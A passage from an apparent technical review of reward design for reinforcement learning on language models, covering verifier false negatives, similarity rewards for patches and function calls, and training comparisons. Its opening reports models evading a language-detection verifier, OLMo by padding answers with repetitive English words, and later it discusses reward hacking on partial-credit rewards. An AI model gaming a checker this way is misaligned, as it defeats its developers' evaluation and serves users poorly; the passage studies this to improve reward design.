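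Their most extreme verifier rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. At first that was nearly every answer, so the false-negative rate started close to 100% and the models had almost nothing to learn from. The rate then fell quickly and accuracy rose, after a longer delay than in the format runs. Qwen had switched to Chinese, and OLMo had started inserting repetitive English words into its answers, which stopped the program from classifying them as English.

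False positives, including credit for sums that were nearly right, did far more lasting damage in the same study.

### Repairing a real checker

Xu and colleagues studied rejections that a checker, Prime Verifier, made on its own. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each question in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and collected about 226,000 properly formatted answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Two language models regraded these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues counted those as false negatives. They checked 200 of them by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

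The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate. The model wrote about a million answers, so if nearly all of the others were correct and accepted, the false-negative rate would be only about 10%, in line with the rates for other mathematics checkers. The rate was probably higher on the 5,000 hard questions used for training, where about 20% of all rollouts were false negatives.

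To repair the rewards, they trained TinyV, a small language model that takes a second look whenever Prime Verifier rejects an answer. It added about 6% to the training time. They chose training questions that were known to produce false negatives, so the benefit on an ordinary mix of questions would probably be smaller. These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
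| --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the 2.64-point difference in the average comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the scores differ by 0.2 points. The second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 57.17% to 59.97%, and again gained the most on HardVerify-Math.

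The benchmarks used different graders, which complicates the comparison. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, so the 10-point gap there should reflect a difference in correctness and not just in notation. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks. If the model trained with TinyV more often gave correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, those scores would understate its improvement.

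Xu and colleagues also give a theorem that false negatives slow learning. But the theorem assumes that the model's success rate is lower at every step when the rewards contain false negatives, which is much of what it is meant to show, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Delay or lasting loss

Egashira and colleagues mostly found that learning was delayed, while Xu and colleagues found that the model was still worse at the end of training. The training budget explains part of the difference. A model that learns more slowly is behind when training stops, and a researcher who looks only at the final score can't tell a delay from a permanent loss. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, they could run only 250 steps, and the delayed runs finished further behind.

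A penalty for drifting from the original model can make the loss of accuracy permanent. The reward pushes the policy away from the original model and the penalty pulls it back, but random errors weaken only the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the two then balance at a lower accuracy, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues get the same result when they add the penalty to their analysis. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors lowered scores in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though part of that drop may come from training without GRPO's usual clipping.

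However, the penalty probably doesn't explain the loss in *TinyV*. Xu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001, and in El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a penalty that weak hardly changes the final accuracy unless J is close to 0.

More likely, their model had no simple way to avoid rejection. In the arithmetic task, a single habit, such as leaving out the equation marker, prevented rejection on every question. Prime Verifier, however, compares each answer with a reference worded by someone else. One question asks which shows the correct time more often, a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and Prime Verifier rejected "stopped". No general habit would lead a model to that exact sentence. This would also explain why false negatives remained common throughout training.

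Wrongly rejecting answers because of their format can also hurt training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study led by Cai in which a model trained on such faulty rewards scored 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the researchers corrected the updates for the estimated error rate.

A verifier may reject every answer to some type of question. Every answer in those groups then gets a reward of zero, and the model has no accepted form to move towards. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on such questions can at best plateau, but they report no experiment on this. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless list the claim among the findings on false negatives. The results on HardVerify-Math fit a milder version, in which the model falls behind mainly on the kinds of questions where the checker often fails. The model still improved on those questions when trained with Prime Verifier alone, so either some of what it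 learned elsewhere must have carried over, or the checker accepted enough answers to help.

For multi-solution tasks, the effect of wrongful rejection depends heavily on whether the prompt gives any clue to which solution the dataset recorded. Suppose 60% of the recorded WordPress calls include the optional user agent, 40% omit it, and nothing in the request shows which to expect. A policy that includes it 60% of the time matches the reference in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always includes it matches in 60%. The reward therefore favours dropping the shorter call entirely, even though it is the recorded answer for 40% of requests. With an even split, the rejections act more like random errors, which slow learning without favouring either form across the dataset.

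### What a recovered score leaves out

A model gets around false negatives by no longer giving the valid answers that were rejected. The arithmetic experiments therefore don't show that false negatives are mostly harmless, even though the model gets around them.

In the experiment with English answers, the verifier rejected correct answers only when the detector classified them as English, so its false-negative rate was the share of correct answers classified as English. When that rate fell, the model was producing fewer such answers, and this change allowed its accuracy to recover. Qwen's Chinese answers and OLMo's padded ones count as full successes in the accuracy figures, but a user who asked in English would not see them that way.

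The harm from wrongful rejection depends on what the model stops producing. Nothing is lost if it stops using an equation marker or writing 45° instead of π/4. It matters more to a chemist if the model stops proposing a synthesis whose starting materials are already in stock. The arithmetic task can't show this kind of loss, because each sum has only one right answer and the rejected outputs differed only in presentation.

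Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, doesn't reveal the loss either. A model that gives the same correct answer 16 times scores as well as one that gives 16 different correct answers. For Qwen, pass@16 was 91.0% with the perfect verifier, 88.8% when the verifier rejected the equation marker, and 89.4% when it rejected half of the correct answers at random. Researchers would have to count the different kinds of correct answers before and after training to find out whether alternatives survive. Neither Egashira and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did this for a task with several distinct solutions.

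The model may also still be able to give the answer it has stopped giving unprompted, so "lost" may be too strong a word. Qwen might have gone back to English if asked, but Egashira and colleagues don't report testing this.

More reinforcement learning with a corrected verifier might bring the rejected answers back slowly, if at all, because the algorithm can only reward outputs that the policy samples. An alternative whose probability has dropped to 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and Rad and colleagues show that in their model an output with zero probability stays at zero. It is therefore better to repair the verifier before training.

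Accurate rewards can narrow a policy too. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, they lead GRPO to concentrate gradually on whichever correct answer the model preferred at the start. When the reward wrongly rejects valid alternatives, the recorded answer can take over instead, even if it was originally the model's least frequent correct answer.

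## How similarity rewards are computed

A graded similarity reward depends on what its designer counts as a match. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues count matching characters in a patch, while Ni and colleagues mainly count matching arguments in a function call.

### Matching characters in a patch

The patch reward has two branches:

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format
- R = ratio(model's patch, developers' patch) otherwise

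The ratio comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's *difflib*, the language's standard module for comparing texts:

ratio = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no matching characters score 0.

To find M, the program looks for the longest unbroken run of characters that both texts contain. It then repeats the search to the left of that run, and again to the right, until nothing more matches. If several runs tie for longest, it takes the one that starts earliest in the first text. It never revisits a choice, so M isn't always as large as it could be.

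Python's documentation shows the effect with the words "tide" and "diet", which have no sequence of two or more letters in common. If "tide" comes first, the program pairs the "t" in each word. No letters come before the "t" in "tide" or after it in "diet", so the program finds no other matches. M is therefore 1, and the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. If "diet" comes first, the program pairs the two "d"s and then the two "e"s, and the ratio is 0.5. A reward can therefore depend on which patch the programmer passes to the function first.

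Moving code lowers the score a lot under this rule. Suppose a fix adds two lines of equal length that have little text in common and work in either order. A model that writes them in the opposite order from the developers gets about 0.5, because once the program has matched one line, it can't match the other, which comes before the matched line in one version and after it in the other.

By default, if the second text has at least 200 characters, `SequenceMatcher` treats a character as junk when its repeats after the first appearance make up more than 1% of that text. In a 1,000-character patch, this rules out any character that appears 12 or more times, which probably includes the space and most of the common letters. `SequenceMatcher` then has to build matching runs around rarer characters, so two patches that differ only slightly can get a surprisingly low ratio. Programmers can turn this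 setting off, and they have good reason to when they use the ratio as a reward for patches.

The choice of text to compare matters as much as the method of comparison. If a fix changes one character in a 10,000-character file, a model that returns the file untouched gets a similarity ratio above 0.999. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues avoid this by comparing the changes instead of the whole files. Their model writes search-and-replace edits, which quote the lines to be changed and then give the new version. In the example that comes with their code, the developers added type hints to the first line of a two-line sorting function. The model's edit makes the same change and scores 1.0, without having to repeat the second line.

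Their published code also has a version for unified diffs, the format that programmers usually use for patches. A unified diff normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, which match automatically if the model edits the right place. Part of such a score therefore reflects whether the model found the right place, whatever it did there. (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues warn that they reorganized the code before release and that it may not behave exactly like the version they trained with.)

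### Matching arguments in a function call

Ni and colleagues call their reward Sim-RL. It also gives −1 for a format error, and its format rules cover function and argument names as well as layout. The output must contain exactly one marked block of reasoning, and each call must be a JSON object with a name and arguments. The name must belong to an available function, and that function must define every argument in the call. A single invented argument name therefore results in a reward of −1, however good the rest of the call is.

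An output that passes these checks gets the sum of two terms, one for function calls and one for plain text. Let P be the list of calls that the model wrote and G the reference list. The term for calls is

R_fc = Σ sim(p, g) / (|P| + |G| − |P ∩ G|)

The sum runs over pairs of calls, which the program forms by taking the model's calls one at a time and matching each to the most similar unused reference call with the same function name. An unmatched call adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator, so missing and extra calls both lower the reward. This design is called intersection over union because it divides what two collections share by everything that appears in either.

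The similarity of two paired calls has the same form:

sim(p, g) = Σ s(p_k, g_k) / |keys(p) ∪ keys(g)|

Here k runs over the argument names that appear in both calls, and the denominator counts the names that appear in at least one. The score s for a single argument depends on the type of value:

- For strings, s is the ROUGE-L score.
- For numbers and true-or-false values, s is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.
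- For anything else, such as a list, the program converts both values to text and gives 1 only if the texts are identical.

ROUGE-L is a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, allowing gaps. Dividing L by the number of words in the output gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The version in Sim-RL is the harmonic mean of the two, which for an output of m words and a reference of n words simplifies to

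ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

If the reference is "book a quiet table for two people" and the model writes "book a table for two", all five of the model's words appear in the reference in the same order, so L is 5 and the score is 10/12, or 0.83. The formula has the same form as 2M / T, but it counts words instead of characters.

These definitions reproduce the scores that Ni and colleagues give for their two examples. The short WordPress call has the right address, so that argument scores 1. The two calls together use two argument names, so the overall score is 1/2, or 0.5. In the label example, "a4" and "A4" are single words that differ only in capitalization, which ROUGE-L ignores, so the score is 1.0. An exact comparison gives 0 in both cases.

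So the short WordPress call, though valid, still loses half its reward, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on how much the omission matters. If the reference included four optional arguments along with the required one, the short call would be just as correct but would get 0.2. A model also loses credit for writing a default that the reference leaves out.

ROUGE gives "a4" a full score because it ignores capitals, which happens to be right in this case. Hugging Face, whose software includes a widely used version of ROUGE, describes it as a metric for summaries and translations. Capitals rarely matter in those, but they can matter in a function call. On a Linux computer, "README" and "readme" can be different files, and a call that opens the wrong one would still get 1.0.

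Punctuation causes similar problems. According to its documentation, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, another implementation, by default replaces every character other than letters and digits with a space. If Sim-RL does the same, the programming languages C, C++ and C# all become "c", and a call with the wrong one gets full marks. An exact comparison would have avoided these false positives.

A nearly correct value gets partial credit or none, depending on how the dataset stores it. A number that is close but wrong gets 0. A date stored as the string "2026-05-02" gets 0.67 when the reference is "2026-05-01", because two of its three parts match. It would get the same score if the error meant booking a hotel for the wrong night.

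Sim-RL also makes two mistakes with order. It correctly ignores the order of arguments within a call, since it looks them up by name. But if an argument is itself a JSON object, converting it to text in Python preserves the order of its contents, so the same contents in a different order get a score of 0. Sim-RL also ignores the order of whole calls, even when it matters. If the reference copies a file and then deletes the original, a model that deletes the file first and then tries to copy it still gets 1.0, because it has written the same two calls.

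For answers in plain text, the reward is the ROUGE-L score of the whole answer. In one example from Ni and colleagues, a user asks for an airport's international code and its number of runways. The model has already looked up the airport earlier in the conversation, so the reference is a sentence with the answer. The model looks it up again and gets 0, because the reference contains no call to compare with. Ni and colleagues present this score as an advantage, and repeating the lookup is wasteful, but the program doesn't check whether the information was already in the conversation. It would also give 0 to a necessary lookup if the dataset had recorded a text answer at that point.

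### A mismatch in the published formulas

Ni and colleagues' pseudocode for Sim-RL doesn't match their equation. The equation divides by |P| + |G| − |P ∩ G|, while the pseudocode divides by |P| + |G|. The variable for this sum is named "union_size", but the sum counts every matched pair twice. If the pseudocode is taken literally, a single perfect call would score 1/2.

The equation is ambiguous too, because P ∩ G could mean the pairs that the program formed or only the calls that are exactly identical. Only one combination fits the published scores:

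| Call | Published score | Equation, counting pairs | Equation, counting identical calls | Pseudocode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordPress call without the user agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Label call with "a4" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pseudocode is probably just missing a subtraction. For many groups of rollouts the difference wouldn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so halving every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. It does matter when rollouts contain different numbers of calls. If the model writes the one correct call and a needless second one, the equation gives it 0.5, half the score of a perfect answer. The pseudocode gives it 1/3, two thirds of its score for a perfect answer, and so penalizes needless calls less.

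The error would also interfere with a step that saves compute. Ni and colleagues discard groups whose average reward is exactly 0 or 1, since these provide no training signal. With the pseudocode's denominator, a group of perfect calls would average 0.5, so it would stay in the batch.

### When a wrong copy beats a right alternative

Both rewards measure resemblance to the reference, and in code a small difference in text can reverse the meaning. Suppose the developers' fix contains this line, which checks whether x is positive:

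`if x > 0:`

One rollout has `if x < 0:`, which is wrong. Another has `if 0 < x:`, which is equivalent to the reference. Each line is nine characters long, including spaces, so T is 18 for either comparison.

For the wrong line, `SequenceMatcher` matches the five characters before the comparison sign and the three after it, so M is 8 and the ratio is 16/18, or 0.89. For the right line, it first matches "if" and the space after it. The remaining matches are all one character long, so it takes the earliest in the line, which is the 0. Only the colon follows the 0 in the reference, so M is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the ratio is 10/18, or 0.56. Python's documentation suggests 0.6 as a rough threshold for a close match, so only the wrong line would count as one.

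A better matching procedure wouldn't solve this. The right line shares at most 6 characters with the reference in the same order, so the best possible match would raise its score only to 0.67. If ROUGE-L drops punctuation, it also gives the right line 0.67, but it gives the wrong line 1.0, because dropping punctuation removes the comparison sign, which is the only difference between that line and the reference.

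Suppose the policy writes four rollouts, three with the wrong line and one with the right alternative. The mean reward is 0.806 and the standard deviation is 0.144. Each wrong rollout gets an advantage of (0.889 − 0.806) / 0.144 = +0.58, and the right one gets (0.556 − 0.806) / 0.144 = −1.73. A perfect verifier would give the same advantages with the signs reversed. An exact-match reward would give all four rollouts 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. The graded reward is worse than exact match for this group because it trains the model to write the wrong line.

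If one of the four rollouts reproduces the reference, the advantages look like this:

| Rollout | Similarity | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with similarity | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `if x > 0:` (the reference) | 1.00 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1 |
| `if x < 0:` (wrong, two rollouts) | 0.89 | −0.58 | +0.33 | −1 |
| `if 0 < x:` (right) | 0.56 | −0.58 | −1.67 | +1 |

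Similarity treats the right alternative much worse than exact match does, and makes the wrong lines more likely.

The problem persists in real patches, which are longer than one line, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and so magnifies even small differences between rollouts. If 91 characters of identical code surround each version, the wrong patch scores 0.99 and the right one scores 0.96. In a group with three of these wrong patches and one right one, each wrong patch still gets an advantage of +0.58, while the right one gets −1.73.

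Similarity can still be a useful guide to correctness. A patch that edits the wrong function shares little with the developers' patch, so a similarity reward will rightly rank it below one that edits the right function but gets a detail wrong. The ranking becomes unreliable when wrong answers are near-copies of the reference and right ones aren't. How often that happens depends on the policy and the task, and it may become more common as a model improves and makes fewer gross mistakes. In Ni and colleagues' own comparison, the model trained with Sim-RL outscored the one trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

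Wei, Duchenne and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage working fixes that look different. It can also reward wrong fixes in their place.

### What half credit is worth within a group

Sim-RL gives the short WordPress call a reward of 0.5, which looks like a compromise between full credit and none. Whether that reward reinforces the call depends on the other rollouts, and sometimes it makes no difference.

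In a group of eight rollouts where seven calls match the reference and one omits the user agent, the incomplete call's advantage is −2.65 under both exact match, which gives it a reward of 0, and Sim-RL, which gives it 0.5. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so the advantages depend only on how many rollouts received each reward. Without that division, Sim-RL would still penalize the incomplete call, but half as much as exact match would.

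Partial credit has an effect when the group contains a third kind of answer. Consider again a group of four WordPress calls, of which two match the reference, one omits the user agent, and one has the wrong website. Suppose the call with the wrong website includes the user agent and differs from the reference only in the ending of the address, `org` instead of `com`. If ROUGE-L splits the address at its punctuation, two of its three words match, including `https`. The address scores 0.67 and the user agent scores 1, so the whole call scores 0.83.

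| Call | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Sim-RL reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the reference (two rollouts) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Right site, no user agent | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.63 |
| Wrong site, with user agent | 0 | −1 | 0.83 | 0 |

The call that would have answered the user's question gets a larger penalty than it did under the pass-or-fail check, while the call about somebody else's website gets no penalty. If the program instead treats the address as a single word, the wrong call scores 0.5, the same as the short one, and the advantages are the same as under the pass-or-fail check. Either way, partial credit doesn't help the valid alternative in this group.

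Sim-RL helps most when no rollout in the group matches the reference, which is most likely early in training or on hard prompts. If one rollout is the short WordPress call and the other three use the wrong function, Sim-RL gives rewards of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the short call gets an advantage of +1.73. Exact match would give all four rollouts 0, leaving nothing to learn from. Once the model often reproduces the reference, the short call's 0.5 reward falls below the group's average, and the call becomes less likely again. If all the rollouts are short calls, they all get 0.5, and the model learns nothing from the group.

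The −1 for a bad format can also change the sign of an advantage. If one of the three wrong patches in the earlier group has a format error, its reward drops from 0.89 to −1 and the group's mean falls to 0.33. The right alternative, still at 0.56, then has an advantage of +0.28. The other two wrong patches get +0.71 each, so the update makes all three patches more likely but reinforces the wrong ones more strongly.

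### Earlier overlap rewards

Rewards based on overlapping text are older than GRPO. Two of the best-known measures, BLEU for translation (2002) and ROUGE for summaries (2004), were designed to evaluate finished systems, and researchers later used them as rewards. BLEU counts how many of an output's short word sequences also appear in a reference.

The original motive had more to do with how rarely a model earned anything than with fairness to alternative answers. As Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, explain, a text generator that picks one word after another gets an extremely sparse reward if only a single sentence counts as correct. Liu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, give the same reason for using a similarity reward with almost the same form as Sim-RL's. Their model translated commands such as "walk twice"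 into sequences of actions, in this case WALK WALK. The reward was

R = C / (m + n − C)

where C is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions that the output and the reference share, and m and n are the lengths of the two sequences. A model that walked only once would get 1 / (1 + 2 − 1) = 0.5.

Each command in that dataset has one correct sequence of actions, so there were no valid alternatives for the reward to penalize. When the formula of Liu, An and colleagues is applied character by character to the lines of code above, the wrong line still scores higher (5/13, or 0.38) than the right alternative (3/15, or 0.20).

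It was obvious from the start that a text can have several good translations or summaries, and BLEU could compare an output with more than one reference. But *References Matter* (2025) points out that people write very different summaries of the same text, so scoring against one reference or a few has inherent drawbacks. Measures like BLEU remain popular because they are simple and take little compute.

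Adding references can introduce new errors. Schmidt and Hofmann define the reward against a set of references as the output's similarity to the closest one. To save time, BLEU instead takes the best match for each word or phrase separately. Schmidt and Hofmann treat the two calculations as equivalent, but they can give different results. In the contest problem about two numbers that add up to 10, the accepted answers were "4 6" and "1 9". If the reward counts single words, the wrong answer "4 9" gets full marks because 4 appears in one reference and 9 in the other. It gets only half marks when compared with either reference as a whole.

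Schmidt and Hofmann's own proposal was to compare meanings instead of spellings. They used BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each word and its context into a list of numbers, and scored a word by

exp(−γ d²)

where d is the distance between the lists for the output and the reference, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly the reward falls as the distance grows. With a very large γ, only an exact copy of the reference earns anything, so the same formula covers both a graded reward and something close to a pass-or-fail one. They developed it on sentences from books, where replacing a word with a near-synonym usually does little harm. To work on patches, such a measure would have to place `>` and `<` far apart, even though the two signs appear in nearly identical contexts.

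## Training comparisons of graded and pass-or-fail rewards

Graded rewards could help training in two ways. They can provide a learning signal on more prompts, because rollouts that all miss the reference may still earn different scores. They can also be fairer to valid alternatives, which lose less reward than under an exact match. A reward can have either benefit without the other. Giving 0.2 to every call with the right function name creates score differences within a group, but it scores the short WordPress call no higher than a call about the wrong website. Changing an exact-match check to account for default values makes it fairer, but the reward still has only two values.

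Graded rewards did better in three of the direct comparisons below, and pass-or-fail did better in two. None of the five measured fairness separately.

### Bug fixing

For *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct twice with the same setup. One run rewarded the model's patch for its similarity to the developers' patch. The other gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other patch. Both gave −1 for a badly formatted answer. Each training step covered 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the main run lasted 1,600 steps.

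The researchers then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, supplying the files that needed changing and taking one patch per issue. The model trained with the similarity reward fixed 34.8% of the issues, and the one trained with the exact-match reward fixed fewer.

The exact-match run gave the model very little to learn from, since the average reward was still about zero at the end. The model could learn formatting, though, because well-formatted and badly formatted rollouts in a group get different rewards even when none is an exact match. This probably explains why both models ended up with similar format accuracy.

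That similarity makes the comparison more informative than one with the untrained model. Before training, Llama formatted only 12.2% of its edits correctly and fixed 5.4% of the issues. After training with the similarity reward, it formatted 95.6% correctly. About 44% of its correctly formatted edits fixed the issue before training, compared with 36% after. The untrained model may have managed the format mostly on easy issues, so its higher share doesn't mean it was better at repair. Much of the improvement over the untrained model could therefore come from formatting, but formatting can't explain the gap between the two trained models.

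SWE-bench Verified runs each patch against tests, so the similarity reward produced more patches that work, not just patches that look more like the developers'. But exact match is a weak baseline when the model almost never earns the reward. The result is good evidence that rewarding the model more often helps. It is little evidence that similarity rewards treat valid alternative solutions fairly, because the score doesn't distinguish working patches that resemble the developers' from those that take another approach.

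*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared lexical (by text) and semantic (by meaning) measures of patch similarity and found that lexical scores below 0.5 were unreliable for training, probably because the score depends mostly on accidental matches when two patches share little text. Ignoring low scores would remove some of this noise, but it would also remove all credit from a working patch written very differently from the developers' patch. It also wouldn't help with the earlier example, in which `if x < 0:` scored 0.89 and the correct `if 0 < x:` scored 0.56, since both scores are above 0.5.

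### A very small model

Ni and colleagues compared four rewards for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before the reinforcement learning, they distilled it by training it to imitate the word probabilities of a model with 8 billion parameters. The four rewards were a pass-or-fail reward, their own Sim-RL, the graded reward from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), and a reward based on SWiRL, a method in which another model scores each step.

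The researchers tested the results on two function-calling benchmarks, version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv3) and the newer ACEBench.

| Reward | BFCLv3 | ACEBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (distillation only) | 49.56 | 39.00 |
| Pass-or-fail | 51.05 | 35.70 |
| ToolRL | 48.59 | 40.50 |
| SWiRL | 51.10 | 40.30 |
| Sim-RL | 51.70 | 53.00 |

Sim-RL beat pass-or-fail by 0.65 points on BFCLv3 and by 17.3 on ACEBench. The BFCLv3 gap could easily be noise. Ni and colleagues also ran Sim-RL after seven different combinations of distillation settings, and the final BFCLv3 scores ranged from 50.62 to 51.83, which includes the pass-or-fail score. On ACEBench, the same seven runs scored between 47.80 and 53.00. The published comparison uses the best of them, but even the worst beat pass-or-fail by 12.1 points.

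Unlike BFCLv3, ACEBench requires Python-style function calls, whereas the training data had them in JSON. A model can therefore do badly on ACEBench just because it has overfitted to JSON. When Ni and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the training data in the ordinary way, its ACEBench score fell from 27.20 to 2.10, while its BFCLv3 score fell only from 47.33 to 44.58. The pass-or-fail reward may have had a milder form of the same effect, since it raised the BFCLv3 score by 1.5 points and lowered the ACEBench score by 3.3. If so, the large gap mainly shows that Sim-RL's gains transfer better to an unfamiliar format.

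Ni and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the penalty on valid alternatives. If this were the main cause, the pass-or-fail model would probably have done worse in the familiar format too, unless few of the BFCLv3 questions have valid alternatives. Sim-RL also can't have helped by accepting Python-style calls, because it gives −1 to any call that isn't a JSON object.

Partial credit alone doesn't explain the gain either. ToolRL's reward is graded too, but it added only 1.5 points on ACEBench and lost 1 point on BFCLv3. Unlike ToolRL's reward, Sim-RL gives partial credit for similar strings and scores plain-text answers. The experiment changes both features at once, so either might be responsible.

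The difference may also arise because the graded reward provides a training signal more often. A pass-or-fail reward should produce more groups in which every answer gets the same score, which Ni and colleagues discard. Counting these groups under each reward would show how much training the pass-or-fail model missed.

The pass-or-fail result comes from a single starting point, but Ni and colleagues report Sim-RL results from more than one. Sim-RL raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's ACEBench score from every reported starting point, by 4.8 to 15.5 points. It did not improve the 8-billion-parameter teacher's ACEBench score, which went from 72.90 to 72.70.

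### Opposite results in function calling

Qian and colleagues found that finer-grained rewards worked better. They trained three small models on 4,000 examples with four versions of the reward for correctness. The strictest version pays only if the whole set of calls matches the reference. The next one credits the function names separately but still requires all of a call's arguments to match. The third also credits argument names and values separately, though the names must match exactly. The most detailed version gives partial credit for overlapping names as well. These are the overall BFCLv3 scores:

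| Reward for correctness | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.41% | 33.04% | 22.09% |
| Whole set of calls must match | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |
| Function names credited separately | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Argument names and values also separate | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| Partial credit for overlapping names too | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |

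The most detailed reward beat the strictest one by 9.5 points on the smallest model, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.2 on Llama. Qian and colleagues also saw the models' training rewards rise more slowly under the stricter versions, which fits the idea that those versions provide a less frequent signal. (The strictest version isn't purely pass-or-fail, because all four add a separate point for correct formatting.)

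The overall scores don't show that the models gained on different kinds of questions. Some BFCLv3 questions offer no suitable function, so the model should not make a call. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 56% of these right after training with the most detailed reward and only 12% with the strictest. Its scores on the synthetic questions that check how a call is written were nearly the same, at 78% and 76%. Llama scored about 62% on the questions with no suitable function under both rewards, but on writing calls it scored 74% with the most detailed reward and 52% with the strictest. Accepting valid alternative calls can't directly explain Qwen's gain, because it came on questions where every call is wrong.

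The most detailed reward isn't very fair to valid alternatives. All four versions require argument values to match exactly, so writing "a4" instead of "A4" loses credit in each. On the most detailed version's scale from −3 to 3, the short WordPress call would earn 0.75, while a call with the wrong website and the right user agent would earn 1.5.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their pass-or-fail reward is 1 only if the model puts its reasoning in the required format and its calls match the reference. They compared it with a reward that also gives 0.2 for the format alone, and with one that adds another 0.2 for the right function name. They tested the models on the single-turn part of BFCL, which has a synthetic set and a "live" set of more realistic requests.

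| Reward | Synthetic | Live | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-or-fail | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
| Partial credit for format and function name | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |

Adding credit for the function name raised the synthetic score by 0.7 points but lowered the live score by 3.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, with the model learning to earn partial credit without learning to get the whole call right. That is plausible, but they offer no measurement to support it, such as how often each trained model chose the right function but gave it wrong arguments.

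The effects are also fairly small. Crediting the format lowered scores by 1.1 points on average, about as much as removing the 60,000 training examples that came from the xLAM dataset (1.2 points).

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Qian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
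| Starting point | Instruction-tuned models | Instruction-tuned model |
| Training examples | 4,000 | About 70,000 |
| Partial credit | Format, overlapping names, each correct value | Format, function name |
| Benchmark | All of BFCLv3, including multi-turn tasks | Single-turn BFCL questions |
| Better reward | Graded, by 1.6 to 9.5 points | Pass-or-fail, by 1.1 to 2.2 points |

Two of these differences probably explain the conflict, though neither paper tests this. One is the model's strength before training. On the full BFCLv3, untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 42%, while the three smaller models score 19% to 33%. A weak model rarely gets a whole call right, so a strict reward often leaves it with nothing to learn from. Qian and colleagues sampled only four rollouts per prompt. If each rollout has a 20% chance of matching, 41% of groups contain no match. If the chance is 70%, fewer than 1% of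 groups contain no match, but all four rollouts match in 24% of groups, which also leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

The results in *ToolRL* fit this account, since the model with the best initial score gained the least from partial credit. The tiny difference between Sim-RL and pass-or-fail on BFCLv3 also fits, because distillation had already raised that model's score to almost 50. Zhang and colleagues found that their pass-or-fail training helped models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters only a little and larger models much more. A lack of signal could explain that difference, but the limited ability of small models could too.

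The other likely cause is a difference in what earned partial credit. Qian and colleagues reward each correct argument value, so a call with one mistake scores higher than a call with three. In the Zhang experiment, both calls score 0.4 if the format and function name are right. The model can't learn from that reward which wrong call is closer to the reference, and the partial credit goes to the parts that are easiest to get right.

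*ToolRL* gives some evidence that too much credit for formatting is harmful. In its main setup, the score for correct calls has a much wider range than the score for format. When Qian and colleagues shrank the range for correct calls so that both scores had the same maximum, overall accuracy fell by 6.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.2 on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.6 on Llama. The two papers' results may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Testing both forms of partial credit on the same models, at several levels of initial skill, would settle much of the question.

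### The case for pass-or-fail in physics

*Physics-R1* makes the most detailed argument for keeping pass-or-fail rewards. The study trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads text and images, on 2,268 physics problems. The pass-or-fail reward gave 1 for a correct final answer. The graded reward added 0.1 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.2 for a well-formed fraction, and subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law.

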